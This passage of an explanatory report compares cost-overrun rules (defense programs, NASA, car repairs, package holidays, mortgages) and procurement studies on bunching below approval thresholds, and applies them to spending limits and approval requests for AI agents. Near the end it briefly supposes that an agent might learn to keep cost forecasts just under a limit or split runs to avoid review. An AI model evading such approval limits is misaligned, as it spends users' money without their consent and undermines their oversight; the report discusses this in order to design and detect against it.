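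Meanwhile, engineers had stacked a complete inert missile by September. *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) reported that flight tests would start in 2027, earlier than the date GAO had given. The plan for the ground facilities was less settled. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* noted that new cost figures were not yet ready. In October, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) described a possible land purchase under the revised approach.

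On December 5, 2026, an official said that approval was near (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*). The "re-certification" in the headline is the new approval for engineering and manufacturing development, which is separate from the earlier certification that saved the program from termination. Almost three years after the breach, Sentinel's new plan still had not been approved.

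The program therefore continued after losing milestone approval. The loss mainly restricted new contracts, and the Act allows exceptions to that restriction. GAO sees some benefit in the long pause before re-approval, because it gives the Air Force a chance to settle the design of the launch facilities and fix problems with its design tools. Software development was still slower than expected. Because of Sentinel's delays, the Air Force may have to operate the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. It is hard to say how much of this delay comes from the review and how much the program's technical problems would have caused anyway.

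The new approval will also determine when Congress next hears of a breach. If the department sets a unit-cost baseline 81% above the first one and revises the original baseline to match, the next critical breach will occur when the unit cost is about 126% above the first baseline.

### Late notice and frequent certification

Critics often say that Congress learns of breaches too late. In 2016, the Congressional Research Service calculated that up to 255 days could pass between when a program manager first reasonably believed there was a critical breach and the secretary's certification, or 285 if the report coincided with the president's budget. The maximum time from the end of the quarter in which the breach occurred rose from 97 days in 1983 to between 195 and 225 days by 2016.

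Many breaches also come late in a program. GAO found that nearly 40% of those from 1997 to 2009 occurred after a decision to start production. According to the Congressional Research Service, 20 of the 37 breaches between 2007 and 2015 did. By then, the department has paid for most of the development and, like a PRINCE2 board that learns of a problem late, can save little by stopping.

The department replies that early signs can be premature, because senior officials may still be able to prevent a suspected breach by cutting costs or dropping requirements. This is a reasonable argument for letting them try, as PRINCE2 lets a project manager do while a stage remains within tolerance, but a weaker one for keeping Congress uninformed in the meantime. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's senior military officers, introduced an earlier internal warning that prompts a review of some programs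 when their costs reach 10% over the current baseline or 25% over the original. In 2011, officials thought it was too early to tell whether this had prevented any critical breaches.

Critics also regard certification as nearly automatic. POGO counts four terminations among 37 programs, but it appears to have misread the Congressional Research Service's figures. Those figures cover 37 breaches, several by the same programs, and one of the four cancellations the Service describes took place in 2001, before the count begins. The Service lists 24 critical breaches for 2007 to 2015, and three of the cancellations it describes followed them, a rate of one in eight.

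The Act's design makes refusal unlikely. The defense secretary makes the five certifications, most of which depend on judgment, and leads the department that chose the weapon and wants to keep it. Congress can withhold money in a later budget, but it does not have to vote before the program continues. In PRINCE2, by contrast, the decision goes to people above those who exceeded the tolerance. The head of the department's cost office must find the new estimates reasonable, which is a check on optimism, but this official also works for the secretary.

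Still, a low rate of refusal doesn't prove that the reviews are a formality. A program that has become 50% more expensive may be better than any alternative, especially if development is nearly finished. Some managers may also have cut costs or abandoned a weak program earlier to avoid a breach, which would be a success for the Act but would not appear among its cancellations.

The best argument for the Act is that a critical breach forces an investigation the department might otherwise avoid. Before 2009, the reports to Congress sorted the causes of cost growth into broad categories. The analyses of the DDG-1000 and the Apache went further and undercut the programs' own explanations. This benefit is smaller for significant breaches, which require a statement of reasons but no root-cause analysis. The Congressional Research Service found that some reports from 2012 to 2022 explained a breach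 only by saying that costs had grown.

### The 2025 bill and recent defense acts

In July 2025, Representative John Garamendi introduced a bill to speed up the process. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 4372* (2025) would give the acquisition official 30 days after receiving a unit cost report to decide whether a breach had occurred. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 4372 (119th) Bill Overview*, the bill would also shorten the deadline for notifying Congress to 30 days. The current deadline is 45 days, so the change would save about two weeks in a process that can take more than eight months.

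The bill's rule for programs that breach a second time would make a bigger difference. According to a summary by congress.wiki, the department would have to reassess any such program and terminate it within 90 days unless it could fix the problems. This would put pressure on programs like the infrared satellites, which breached four times. It could also end useful programs whose second breach came from a smaller order, unless the quantity exception protected them. PolicySoup lists the bill as still with the House Armed Services Committee.

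The fiscal 2026 defense act, which became law in 2025, reformed much of the weapon-buying system but left the main parts of this rule in place. In the U.S. Code's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold*, it removed the secretary's duty to consult the Joint Requirements Oversight Council about a program's requirements after a critical breach. The secretary must still certify that no cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability, but the alternative no longer has to meet the "joint military requirement". In principle, this makes certification slightly harder, since more alternatives might qualify. The presumption of termination and the other four certifications remain, and the 45-day notice was still in the U.S. Code in September 2026. GAO's 2026 summary of the act's reforms mentions no change to the percentages.

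Congress was still considering the fiscal 2027 act in September 2026, so the act had not changed the rule (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

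## Contracts and laws that require a payer to be asked again

Some contracts and laws let the payer decide again when costs exceed a limit. On many federal contracts, a contractor cannot count on payment above the estimate until a government contracting officer raises the estimate. NASA needs Congress to reauthorize a program after a large overrun, and a repair shop needs the driver's consent before charging much more than it quoted. Under EU law, a traveler can cancel a package holiday if the price rises too far. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, however, the defense secretary decides whether a defense program continues after a critical breach, although Congress supplies the money. US mortgage rules limit some fees but do not require that the borrower be asked.

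| Rule | Who decides | Limit | Forecast or actual cost | If the payer doesn't answer | If nobody asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cost-reimbursement contracts | Contracting officer | Warning at 75% of the estimate, no assured payment above 100% | Forecast for the warning, actual for payment | The estimate remains the limit | The contractor risks bearing the excess |
| NASA programs | Congress | Report at 15% or a six-month delay, stop above 30% | Forecast | Spending stops after 18 months | The 18 months don't start |
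| California car repairs | Customer | Any amount over the estimate | Forecast | No extra charge | No extra charge |
| Washington car repairs | Customer | 10%, or a sum the customer names | Forecast | No charge above the limit | The shop must justify the excess in court |
| Florida car repairs | Customer | 10%, but at least $10 and at most $50 | Forecast | No charge above the limit | The excess is unlawful |
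| EU package holidays | Traveler | 8% of the total price | Price rise announced before the trip | National law decides | No increase |
| US mortgage fees | Nobody | Zero, 10% of a group of fees, or no limit | Actual | No answer needed | The lender refunds the excess |

### Warning before the limit

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs instead of a fixed price. When such a contract is fully funded, a standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Limitation of Cost* (1984), requires the contractor to give written notice in two situations. The first is when the contractor expects the total cost to exceed the estimate by any amount, or to be substantially lower. The second is when it expects its costs so far, plus those of the next 60 days, to exceed 75% of the estimate. Agencies may choose a figure between 75% and 85%, and a period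 between 30 and 90 days.

A contract that finishes exactly on budget also passes 75%, so the 75% notice does not signal an exception. It gives the government time to find more money or prepare to stop. On a $10 million estimate, a contractor spending $500,000 a month would send the notice after spending about $6.5 million, with enough left for seven months. One spending $2 million a month would send it at about $3.5 million, with enough left for a little over three months. If the clause instead required notice when actual spending reached 75%, the faster contractor would have only about five weeks of money left.

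The agent moving a website could use the same rule. With a $25 limit, it would warn the user once the total of its spending so far and its expected spending over the next 20 minutes passed $18.75. That period would have to be at least as long as the user normally takes to answer, or the agent would reach the limit while still waiting.

NASA's warning comes later, when the forecast is well past the baseline. The United States Code's *Baselines and cost controls* covers programs with an estimated life-cycle cost above $250 million. Each program's baseline report names the official who must warn the head of NASA. That official must do so as soon as they have reasonable cause to believe that development will probably cost at least 15% more than the baseline, or that a milestone will probably slip by six months or more. Written reasons follow within 30 days and go to Congress within another 15.

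The head of NASA has 30 days from receiving those reasons to determine whether the breach is likely, and 15 more to report to Congress. If the program is to continue, NASA must also analyze its cost and a range of alternatives within six months, and it can keep spending in the meantime. If the overrun is above 30%, NASA must stop spending on the program 18 months after the report unless Congress has authorized it again, so more than 20 months can pass between the first warning and the end of spending. A delay that adds no cost never stops spending under this rule, however long it is.

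### Percentages, sums and no margin

The California Business and Professions Code requires a car repair shop to get the customer's consent for any charge above the estimate, however small. The shop must get that consent after finding that the estimate is too low and before doing the extra work, so a customer can't agree to all future increases when dropping off the car. The rule applies even when the estimate was honest, though a shop often can't tell what a car needs until someone has taken part of it apart.

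The Revised Code of Washington's *Automotive Repair* (2023) lets a shop charge up to 110% of its written estimate, before sales tax, without asking again. Florida also starts from 10%, but the Florida Statutes' *Notification of charges in excess of repair estimate* (2026) sets a minimum margin of $10 and a maximum of $50. The three rules give similar margins for a small job and very different ones for a large job:

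| Written estimate | California | Washington | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| $500 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| $2,000 | $0 | $200 | $50 |
| $5,000 | $0 | $500 | $50 |

Florida's $10 minimum rarely matters, because the Florida Statutes' *Written motor vehicle repair estimate and disclosure statement required* (2024) requires a written estimate only when the work will cost more than $150. The $50 maximum matters more, since it cuts the tolerance on a $5,000 repair to 1%. This probably leads to more phone calls about expensive repairs, but a call takes the shop about the same effort whether the customer stands to lose $50 or $500. A percentage alone is also a weak limit for an agent. A 25% tolerance allows an overrun of $5 on a $20 task and $500 on a $2,000 one, and a user who would ignore the first might want to hear about the second.

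Washington also lets customers set the limit. On the standard form, a customer can choose a written estimate with a call if the price will exceed it by more than 10%, a call if the price will exceed a dollar figure the customer fills in, or no written estimate. The dollar figure is useful to someone who knows what the car is worth but not what the repair should cost.

For collector cars and some other unusual vehicles, the state doesn't require an estimate. A shop that agrees to provide one must tell the owner that it will charge for time and materials and bill at least every two weeks. Restoration costs are presumably hard to predict, and frequent bills give the owner a chance to stop the work without relying on an unreliable estimate. Frequent billing might also suit an agent doing work that nobody has tried before.

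### Different limits for different costs

The US mortgage disclosure rules introduced in 2015 as part of the federal Regulation Z limit how far fees may exceed their estimates, according to who controls the fee. The lender's own fees may not exceed their estimates. The combined total of government recording fees and fees for certain required services from companies on the lender's list may exceed its estimate by up to 10%. There is no percentage limit on prepaid interest, property insurance or services from a company that the borrower found independently.

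The middle group has a 10% tolerance for the total rather than for each fee. If the estimates are $500, $400 and $100, the fees may total up to $1,100. The $400 fee could therefore rise by 25%, to $500, if the other two stayed the same. With a separate 10% tolerance for each fee, that increase would be a breach even though the total was still acceptable. The lender can revise its estimate only for certain reasons, such as a change the borrower requested. Otherwise it must refund any excess within 60 days of closing.

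EU law allows the organizer of a package trip to raise the price only for certain reasons. The *Collective Commentary about the New Package Travel Directive* reproduces the rule. The rise must result directly from changes in particular costs, such as fuel or taxes imposed by third parties. The contract must reserve the right to raise the price and entitle the traveler to a reduction when those costs fall. The organizer must explain and calculate any rise at least 20 days before the trip. If the rise exceeds 8% of the total price, the traveler may cancel without a fee.

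On a €1,000 holiday, the traveler must accept an extra €80 for fuel but may refuse €81. If the organizer underestimated its own staff costs, it can't pass on any of the difference. The 8% tolerance covers only outside events, which seems fair because the organizer is responsible for its own estimates. A user could similarly set a wide tolerance for changes in the hosting company's prices and a narrow one for the cost of an agent's repeated attempts at the same step. The software would need to record the two kinds of cost separately.

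A California repair shop working from an itemized order also may not change the repair method or the parts without authorization, according to the state's Bureau of Automotive Repair. The rule has no exception for changes that leave the price the same. A customer who agreed to a new part may reasonably object to a used one, even if it costs less.

### Running totals and new baselines

Before doing extra work, a California shop must give the customer a revised total as well as the cost of the addition. A customer who approved $400 and is then asked to approve two $90 increases would see $580 at the second request. A federal contractor's notice must also include a revised estimate of the total cost, and a contracting officer who raises the limit must state the new total.

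A change order directs the contractor to do something different. Under the contracting clause, it also does not authorize spending above the estimate unless it expressly increases the estimate, so extra work can't raise the limit unnoticed. Agents need a similar rule, because users often add small requests during a run. A user who writes "Also fix the contact form" changes the scope but doesn't say how much more they are willing to pay.

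NASA's rule is weaker against cost growth that accumulates across baselines. Once Congress authorizes a program to continue, NASA has 90 days to submit a new baseline report, and later growth presumably counts from that report. A program with an original baseline of $1 billion that continued at $1.4 billion could then reach $1.82 billion, 82% above the original baseline, before another stop. Congress enacted the rule in December 2005, at about the time it added a second limit to the Nunn-McCurdy Act, measured from the original baseline, to catch such growth. The NASA statute has no such limit.

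### Whose consent counts

Only the contracting officer can raise the estimate on a federal contract, and only in writing. A program manager's assurance that the money is coming has no effect. The *FAR Overhaul*, an interim rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, warns that government staff who encourage a contractor to continue without funds may face civil or criminal penalties. These restrictions protect the government from employees who want the work finished but don't control the budget.

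A California driver can name another person to approve increases, but must do so in writing when first authorizing the repair. That person can't be the repair shop, an insurer involved in the claim or anyone acting for either. The exclusion is relevant when a second AI model approves an agent's actions. The second model may be a useful check, but its approval of extra spending is a poor substitute for the user's if the agent's developer supplies and configures both models.

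For NASA, Congress must consent by passing a law, which is a stronger requirement than the defense secretary's certification. An appropriation for the specific program counts if Congress enacts it after receiving the report. Because Congress normally funds agencies every year, an 18-month period will usually include a budget that could meet this condition. Legislators may therefore consent as part of a much larger budget, without voting separately on the overrun, so their vote is weak evidence that they considered the new cost.

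### What silence means

In most of these rules, silence leaves the existing limit in place. If the contracting officer doesn't answer, the contractor may stop at the estimate and the government need not pay for anything beyond it. The interim rewrite tries to prevent this by requiring a prompt written reply once the officer learns that the contractor is nearing the limit. The reply must tell the contractor one of four things:

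- the government has added a specified amount;
- there will be no more money, and the contractor should propose any adjustment to its fee;
- the government is ending the contract;
- the government is still deciding, and the contractor may stop at the limit or continue at its own risk.

After the last reply, the contractor has to decide whether to risk continuing work. If the officer later raises the estimate, the government will normally also cover what the contractor has already spent above the old one, but if the officer refuses, the contractor may have to bear the loss. A contractor close to finishing may think the risk worthwhile, especially if stopping would mean sending a skilled team home.

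An AI agent can't take this risk in the same way, because the user usually owes the provider for the tokens whether or not they approve the extra work. The agent would be risking the user's money. For the legal rule to work here, the provider would have to cover any spending above the limit. Otherwise the software has to stop the agent at the limit, because the threat of not being paid has no effect.

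Stopping a job partway can leave things in a bad state. If a driver doesn't answer the phone, the shop can't charge for the extra work, but the car may be in pieces. In Florida, if a customer cancels after hearing that the repair will exceed the estimate, the shop must promptly put the car back into roughly the condition in which it arrived, unless the customer waives this or the reassembled car would be unsafe. According to the Florida Statutes, the shop may charge for taking the car apart and reassembling it only if it gave notice of those costs in the estimate. An agent's plan could likewise include the price of restoring the old website, so that the user knows what they would pay if they refused approval halfway through.

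EU law leaves each country to decide what a traveler's silence means, so it could count as acceptance in one country and cancellation in another. The directive's chapter on *Changes to the package travel contract before the start of the package* requires the organizer to give the traveler a reasonable period to reply and explain what will happen if no reply comes. Either default can be sensible for a holiday, since a traveler who misses an email might rather pay 9% more than lose the trip. When an agent asks to spend more, silence should normally mean no, but the agent should still state the deadline and whether it will pause, undo its work or deliver what it has finished if no reply comes.

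The EU amended the package-travel rules in 2026. HFW's *Revision of the Package Holidays Directive*, a law firm's summary, describes changes to cancellations, vouchers and refunds, but lists no change to the 8% limit. Member states have 28 months from May 28, 2026 to put the amendments into national law. The US contracting rules are also changing. In June, regulators proposed permanent versions of twenty parts of the acquisition regulation, according to Pillsbury (2026), another law firm.

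### When nobody asks

The car-repair laws penalize a shop for failing to ask. In Washington, a shop that ignores the estimate rules can't sue for more than 110% of what the customer authorized, or hold the car as security for the unauthorized amount. It can still recover the excess if it proves its conduct was "reasonable, necessary, and justified under the circumstances". This exception may help a shop that acted sensibly in an emergency, but it also means some customers will have to argue in court about work they never approved.

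Florida makes it unlawful for a shop to charge above the margin without authorization, or to keep a car because the customer refuses to pay the unauthorized amount. In a 1986 case under this law, a shop had kept the car of a customer whose refusal to pay was "well-justified", and an appeals court sent the case back for an assessment of damages. In 2014 another appeals court reversed a ruling that had prevented Siam Motors from collecting a $3,220 invoice. The trial court had required a written estimate of further repairs, but in those circumstances the law allowed the shop to notify the customer by phone and get oral consent.

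Oral consent is hard to prove, so California requires the shop to record the date and time, who agreed, any phone number it called, the extra work and its cost. The shop must also either copy these details onto the invoice or get the customer to sign an acknowledgment afterward. An agent's software can easily keep such a record, provided it stores the figures the user saw along with the user's click.

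NASA faces much weaker consequences. The statute sets no penalty for failing to report an overrun, and the 18 months begin only when the head of NASA sends the report to Congress, so a late report gives the program more time to spend money. Starting the 18 months on the date of the first warning would remove this advantage, but it would not help if an official never gave a warning.

These texts show which rules lawmakers and regulators chose, but not whether the rules work. They don't show how often contractors give notice on time or how many repair shops call before exceeding an estimate, and case law covers only the few disputes that reach court. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/1024* (2026) says the earlier package-travel directive "worked well overall", but gives no figures on price rises to support this.

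Comparing final bills with estimates across states wouldn't settle the matter either. A California shop with no margin for overruns might quote $550 for a repair that a Washington shop would quote at $500. If both jobs cost $550, the California shop would appear to have estimated perfectly and the Washington shop to have used its whole tolerance, though both customers paid the same. A fair comparison would need the original quotes and final prices for similar repairs, and how often customers refused the extra work when asked.

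## Data on behaviour just below approval thresholds

Purchasing records can show how people respond to a limit. Many governments let officials buy with little formality below a set value and require a more demanding procedure above it. Economists have searched large sets of contracts for purchases that officials adjusted to stay under the limit, and have checked how those contracts turned out. These limits apply to a purchase's initial value, whereas a tolerance applies to later drift from a plan. In both cases, whether an official has to submit to outside scrutiny depends on whether a figure exceeds a set limit.

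### Measuring the pile-up

Without an approval limit, the number of contracts should change smoothly with their value. Suppose an economist uses contracts well away from a $100,000 limit to estimate that, without it, there would be 200 contracts worth $90,000 to $100,000 and 180 worth $100,000 to $110,000. The actual numbers are 300 and 40. There are 100 extra contracts below the limit, which economists call "bunching", and 140 missing above it. The simplest explanation is that officials shrank 100 purchases to fit under the limit and gave up on the other 40. If they had split purchases in half instead, each contract missing above the limit would have added two below it.

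Spending clusters at round numbers such as $100,000 whether or not a rule changes there, which makes it harder to tell how much of a cluster is due to an approval threshold. Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found spikes at multiples of $5,000 throughout US federal contracts. Comparing spending before and after a limit changes is more reliable. The US government raised its limit for simplified purchasing from $100,000 to $150,000 in fiscal 2011. There were spikes at both values for a year, and then the main spike was at $150,000.

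A spike just below the limit shows that officials responded to it, but not why. Palguta and Pertold (2015), in *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, give three possible motives: saving the organization time and money, saving the official effort, and steering the contract to an ally. To tell these motives apart, researchers have to look at who won the contracts and how the work went.

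### Higher prices in the Czech Republic and Hungary

In July 2006, a new Czech law let officials choose which firms could bid for contracts below certain values, as long as they invited at least five. Palguta and Pertold examined more than 45,000 procurements from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion. They found 1,364 more contracts just below the new limits than a smooth curve would predict, about 11% of all contracts that used the new procedure. In construction, the spike stayed at the legal limit instead of rising with building prices, so it probably did not reflect a sudden need for projects of that size.

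Some Czech companies issued shares that belonged to whoever held the certificate, which made their owners untraceable. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found that the chance of such a firm winning tripled among the manipulated contracts. In the paper's 2015 draft, construction contracts just below the limit had final prices 8.9 percentage points higher, relative to the official estimate, when an anonymous firm won than when a traceable firm did. The difference was 6.3 points for services, and there was no clear difference for goods. These results do not prove corruption in any particular case, but a builder's hidden ownership gives the buyer no obvious reason to pay more.

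Hungary introduced a similar rule in 2011 for contracts below 25 million forints, then about $90,000. The investigative outlet Atlatszo reports that one security company won contracts from the state development bank with a bid one forint under the limit. *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017) covers about 51,000 contracts for goods and services from 2009 to 2014. A large spike appeared below the limit after the reform, and it was bigger when a firm with ties to the governing party was among the bidders.

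At the limit, firms that won through the invitation procedure were 32% less productive than those that won open auctions. Much of this gap arose because buyers who would have picked weak firms anyway were more likely to choose the invitation procedure. After correcting for that, Szucs estimated that discretion itself lowered the winners' productivity by 10–12% and raised prices by 6–8%. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), also finds higher prices, less productive contractors and a benefit to politically connected firms.

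Both studies compare the price with the buyer's own estimate. If an official writes down a low estimate to get under the limit, the price looks high even if the government pays no more than before. This may exaggerate the Hungarian price effect, but it can't explain the fall in productivity, which Szucs calculated from the firms' accounts for years before the reform.

### Fewer delays and overruns in Italy and the United States

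In Italy, a government engineer estimates the value of each public construction project from a list of standard costs. Between 2000 and 2005, officials could more easily restrict the bidding to firms of their choice if the estimate was below €300,000, and the rules were looser still below €200,000. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022), in *Procurement with Manipulation*, examined 35,100 projects and found about 400 extra contracts just under €200,000 and 253 just under €300,000. This bunching occurred among ministries and the national road authority, whose heads the government appoints, but not among towns and provinces with elected leaders.

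At the lower limit, delays on the manipulated contracts were 15% lower, and cost overruns 17% lower, than the researchers would otherwise have expected. At the higher limit, both were 35% lower. The same firms won more often, but they were less likely to be at risk of bankruptcy, and firms that had performed well were more likely to win again. The officials seem to have used their freedom to hire builders they trusted.

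At the higher limit, this freedom came with smaller discounts in the winning bids. On a €300,000 project, the smaller discount would add about €6,300 to the initial price and the lower overrun would save about €8,000, so the final bill would hardly change. The main gain would be finishing the work about 25 days closer to schedule.

A 2006 reform provided a test by lowering the limit from €300,000 to €100,000. The appointed officials stopped bunching at the old limit and used restricted bidding less. Their delays rose by an estimated 92% relative to comparable projects. An earlier study, *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018), likewise found that discretion led to more repeat winners without making outcomes worse.

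Carril reached a similar conclusion from US federal contracts awarded between 2006 and 2016, excluding research and development. When contracts worth $100,000 to $150,000 became eligible for the simplified procedure, their average cost overrun fell by $2,800 (32%) and their average delay by 5.7 days (7%). The higher limit also led to more than 4,000 additional contracts a year, worth over $500 million. The old limit had therefore prevented some purchases, although the data can't show how many of them the public needed.

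Lower overruns are weaker evidence of good value than they appear. An overrun is the excess over the contract price, so an official who agrees to a generous price at the start will tend to report a smaller overrun. The Italian study can partly check for this because it also has data on the initial discounts, but Carril has no comparable measure of whether the starting price was fair.

### Why the results differ

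Part of the disagreement comes from what each study could measure:

| Country | Price just below the limit | Delays and overruns |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Higher when an anonymous firm won | No data |
| Hungary | 6–8% higher | No data |
| Italy | Lower at €200,000, higher at €300,000 | Fewer |
| United States | No data | Fewer |

An official who pays more for a reliable builder would look wasteful in the Hungarian data and competent in the American data. But this difference in measurement probably does not explain all of the difference between the findings, since a preference for reliable builders would not lead officials to choose anonymous or less productive firms.

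The officials' motives matter too. Carril modelled officials as either sharing the government's aims or not, and estimated that those who shared them handled 82% of US transactions. In Hungary, Szucs estimated that buyers would give up 25 percentage points more of a contract's value to gain discretion when a politically connected firm took part. Coviello and colleagues attribute the contrast between Italy and the Czech Republic and Hungary to differences in institutions. Italy does not fit a simple ranking of countries, because it combined fairly high corruption with good results from manipulation. Its unusually strict rules may have given honest officials more reason to avoid them.

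The cost of the full procedure could explain why even honest officials keep purchases just below the threshold. Carril estimated that it cost the buyer and seller a combined average of $12,800 per contract. An official planning a $105,000 purchase under the old limit could avoid that cost by dropping $5,000 of less important items. The government would go without those items but might still be better off.

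Evidence from Colombia helps separate the harm of avoiding a limit from the harm of choosing a favored supplier, because officials there must hold an auction on either side of the limit, with a simpler one below it. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, studied about 120,000 contracts from 2018 to early 2024. They found heavy bunching but almost no harm at the lower of the two limits, with no clear effect on the number of bidders, repeat winners or the gap between estimated and final cost. This suggests that the damage in Hungary came mainly from letting officials pick the bidders.

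Other recent studies also give mixed results. *Discretionary Procurement Flexibilization Efficiency and Rent Seeking* (Castro Mendez, Yarygina and Villalba Ortega) found that looser rules in Chile during the pandemic sped up purchasing. Unit prices rose in larger contracts but not in small ones. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) examined later changes to the Czech limits. Reducing discretion lowered prices, but increasing it did not raise them, and politically connected firms showed no gain. The Czech Republic had banned anonymous shares from 2014, which may have made abuse harder.

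These differences lead to opposite advice about where to set a limit. Szucs calculated that the best limit for Hungary would be about 6 million forints, roughly a quarter of the actual one. Carril put the best US limit at $345,000, more than twice the $150,000 then in force.

### Splitting purchases and low estimates

An official can get under a limit by splitting one purchase into several or by recording a lower estimate. Ivars and Olave Cruz give the example of a Colombian agency with a limit of $7,112 that needs something worth $7,250. The agency could record an estimate of $6,900 or buy in two parts of about $4,000 each.

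Splitting seems to be the less common trick, though it is better known. If US officials had been splitting contracts, raising the limit should have reduced the number of contracts, because purchases once split in two would now fit in one. Instead, the number rose. Carril also found almost the same spike among offices that bought from a given firm only once in the year. In Hungary, Szucs added up each agency's yearly purchases from each firm, and the spike remained. In Colombia, the number of extra contracts below the lower limit roughly matched the number missing above it, which points to low estimates. The two numbers did not match at the higher limit, where the researchers suspect more splitting.

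The usual remedy for splitting is to apply the limit to the combined total. Czech law requires officials to estimate the value of a whole project, even if several firms will share the work. US rules, as Carril quoted them in 2021, forbade officials to break up a purchase merely to use the simplified procedure. Applying such rules requires someone to decide which purchases belong together. To detect splitting, Ivars and Olave Cruz looked for contracts of the same type from the same agency, issued within seven days of each other, with similar durations and values within 30%. An official who knew this rule could wait eight days, or divide the purchase into one large part and one small one. A rule that combines everything with the same purpose is harder to evade but requires more judgment.

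Checking combined totals doesn't address low estimates. In Colombia, the estimate determines the procedure but doesn't cap the price, and 13% of contracts under the simplest procedure ended up costing more than estimated. Many of these were probably honest mistakes. A second check when the actual cost exceeds the procedure's limit would catch both honest and deliberate underestimates, although by then the government may have little choice but to pay.

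A tolerance creates the opposite temptation, to start with a high estimate. Using both a fixed limit and a tolerance makes either tactic less attractive, because a low estimate that avoids the first review makes a later exception more likely.

Auditors can also check a random sample of purchases on both sides of the limit, so that officials can't be sure of avoiding scrutiny by staying below it. But audits can backfire. Szucs cites a study by Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz in which rigorous audits made officials more likely to choose the lighter procedure, presumably because a formal auction gives auditors more steps to criticize. Auditors might avoid this by looking at prices and results as well as paperwork. Palguta and Pertold suggest that auditors with little time should start where contracts bunch.

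### Agents without a motive to evade

An official who trims a purchase to stay under an approval threshold may want less paperwork, a quicker delivery or a contract for a friend. An AI agent that goes over budget may have misjudged the work. In that case, the distribution of agents' costs would be smooth across the limit, with no spike just below it and no gap just above. The procurement studies therefore give little reason to expect agents to evade limits deliberately. An agent might learn to do so if its developer rewarded it for finishing without interruptions, but only tests of agents can show whether this happens.

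An agent can split a job without intending to avoid a limit. The agent moving the website might transfer the files in one run, the email accounts in another and the image library in a third. If each run had its own $25 limit, the user could pay $75 for a job they had approved at $20, and no run would trigger an exception. A single limit for the whole plan would prevent this, whatever the reason for the extra runs.

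Remedies that depend on fear of punishment probably carry over less well to agents. Random audits deter officials who worry about their careers, but with agents they would mainly help find mistakes. Software can check the cost of every run, so sampling makes more sense for questions of scope that need a person's judgment.

The companies and people around the agent do have motives. A provider that charges by the token earns more when the agent runs longer, and a developer may want its product to interrupt users less often than competing products. Either could set generous default baselines, and users might accept them to save themselves trouble, much as officials avoid a burdensome procedure.

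A company that runs many agents could check whether their cost forecasts bunch just below the approval limit. Final costs would be misleading, because even honest agents' costs can bunch at the limit if users refuse to pay more and the work stops there. With a $25 limit, a cluster of forecasts at $24.90 and hardly any at $25.10 would be more suspicious, especially if those runs often needed more money.

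## Theory of where to set a limit and when to review

Szucs and Carril gave opposite advice about where to set a purchasing limit, but both weighed the burden of a stricter procedure against the harm it prevents. A user who sets a tolerance for an AI agent faces the same choice. If the agent asks for approval again, it takes the user's time and attention, but if it proceeds without asking, it risks spending money on work the user no longer wants. Mathematical models can identify the best limit under given assumptions, but not whether those assumptions fit a particular agent.

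### The break-even point for asking

Suppose the user has approved $20 for moving the website, and each interruption costs the user the equivalent of $1. The agent has spent the $20 and needs more to finish. The user is more likely to refuse a larger overrun. If the overrun is a fraction x of the budget, the chance of refusal is x/2, so an overrun of 20% has a 10% chance of being refused. If the agent carries on when the user would have refused, it wastes the extra $20x. The expected waste from not asking is therefore x/2 times $20x, or $10x².

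The agent should ask when the expected waste, $10x² for an overrun of x, exceeds the $1 cost of asking, which happens at an overrun of about 32%. At 20%, the expected waste is only 40 cents, so the agent should continue. At 40%, it is $1.60, so the agent should ask. Reducing the cost of asking to 25 cents lowers the break-even point to about 16%. The best tolerance falls only by half when the cost falls to a quarter because the expected waste grows with the square of the overrun.

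If the budget is $200 and an interruption still costs $1, the break-even point is $20, or 10%, compared with about $6 on the smaller job. The best tolerance therefore grows with the budget, but less than proportionally, which puts it between a flat percentage, like Washington's 10% for car repairs, and a flat sum, like Florida's $50 maximum.

If the agent asks only after spending half the overrun, a refusal saves half as much and the break-even point rises from 32% to 45%. This is another reason to act on forecasts.

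The example probably slightly overstates the benefit of asking, because it counts the whole overrun as waste. A user who would have refused may still get some value from the finished website. The chance of refusal is also made up, but a user's past decisions could provide a better figure.

This reasoning is an example of the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to AI agents. The agent compares the result it expects from acting now with the one it expects from asking first, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

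Information is useful for a decision only if it could change that decision. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) makes this point about an agent deciding whether to investigate how badly a disruption has damaged its plan. Investigating has value only if the damage might fall on either side of the point at which the agent would change course. By the same logic, an agent with a $25 limit gains nothing from refining a forecast of $21 to $24, but may gain from refining one of $23 to $28.

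When to ask depends on the stakes as well as the chance of refusal. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a fixed threshold on the probability that a user needs help is not guaranteed to be optimal when other features of the action vary. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the user would object to an email, and an unwanted email would do $500 of damage. Sending it without asking has an expected cost of $10, well above the $1 cost of interrupting the user, so asking is worthwhile even though the user would almost certainly agree.

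The burden of an interruption also changes when one person supervises several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person, who can answer only one question at a time. Each agent can search for the answer itself, ask, or work on other parts of its task. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so no rule that considers each agent separately is optimal. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimated how much pairs of tasks delayed each other reduced the model's cost measure by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules.

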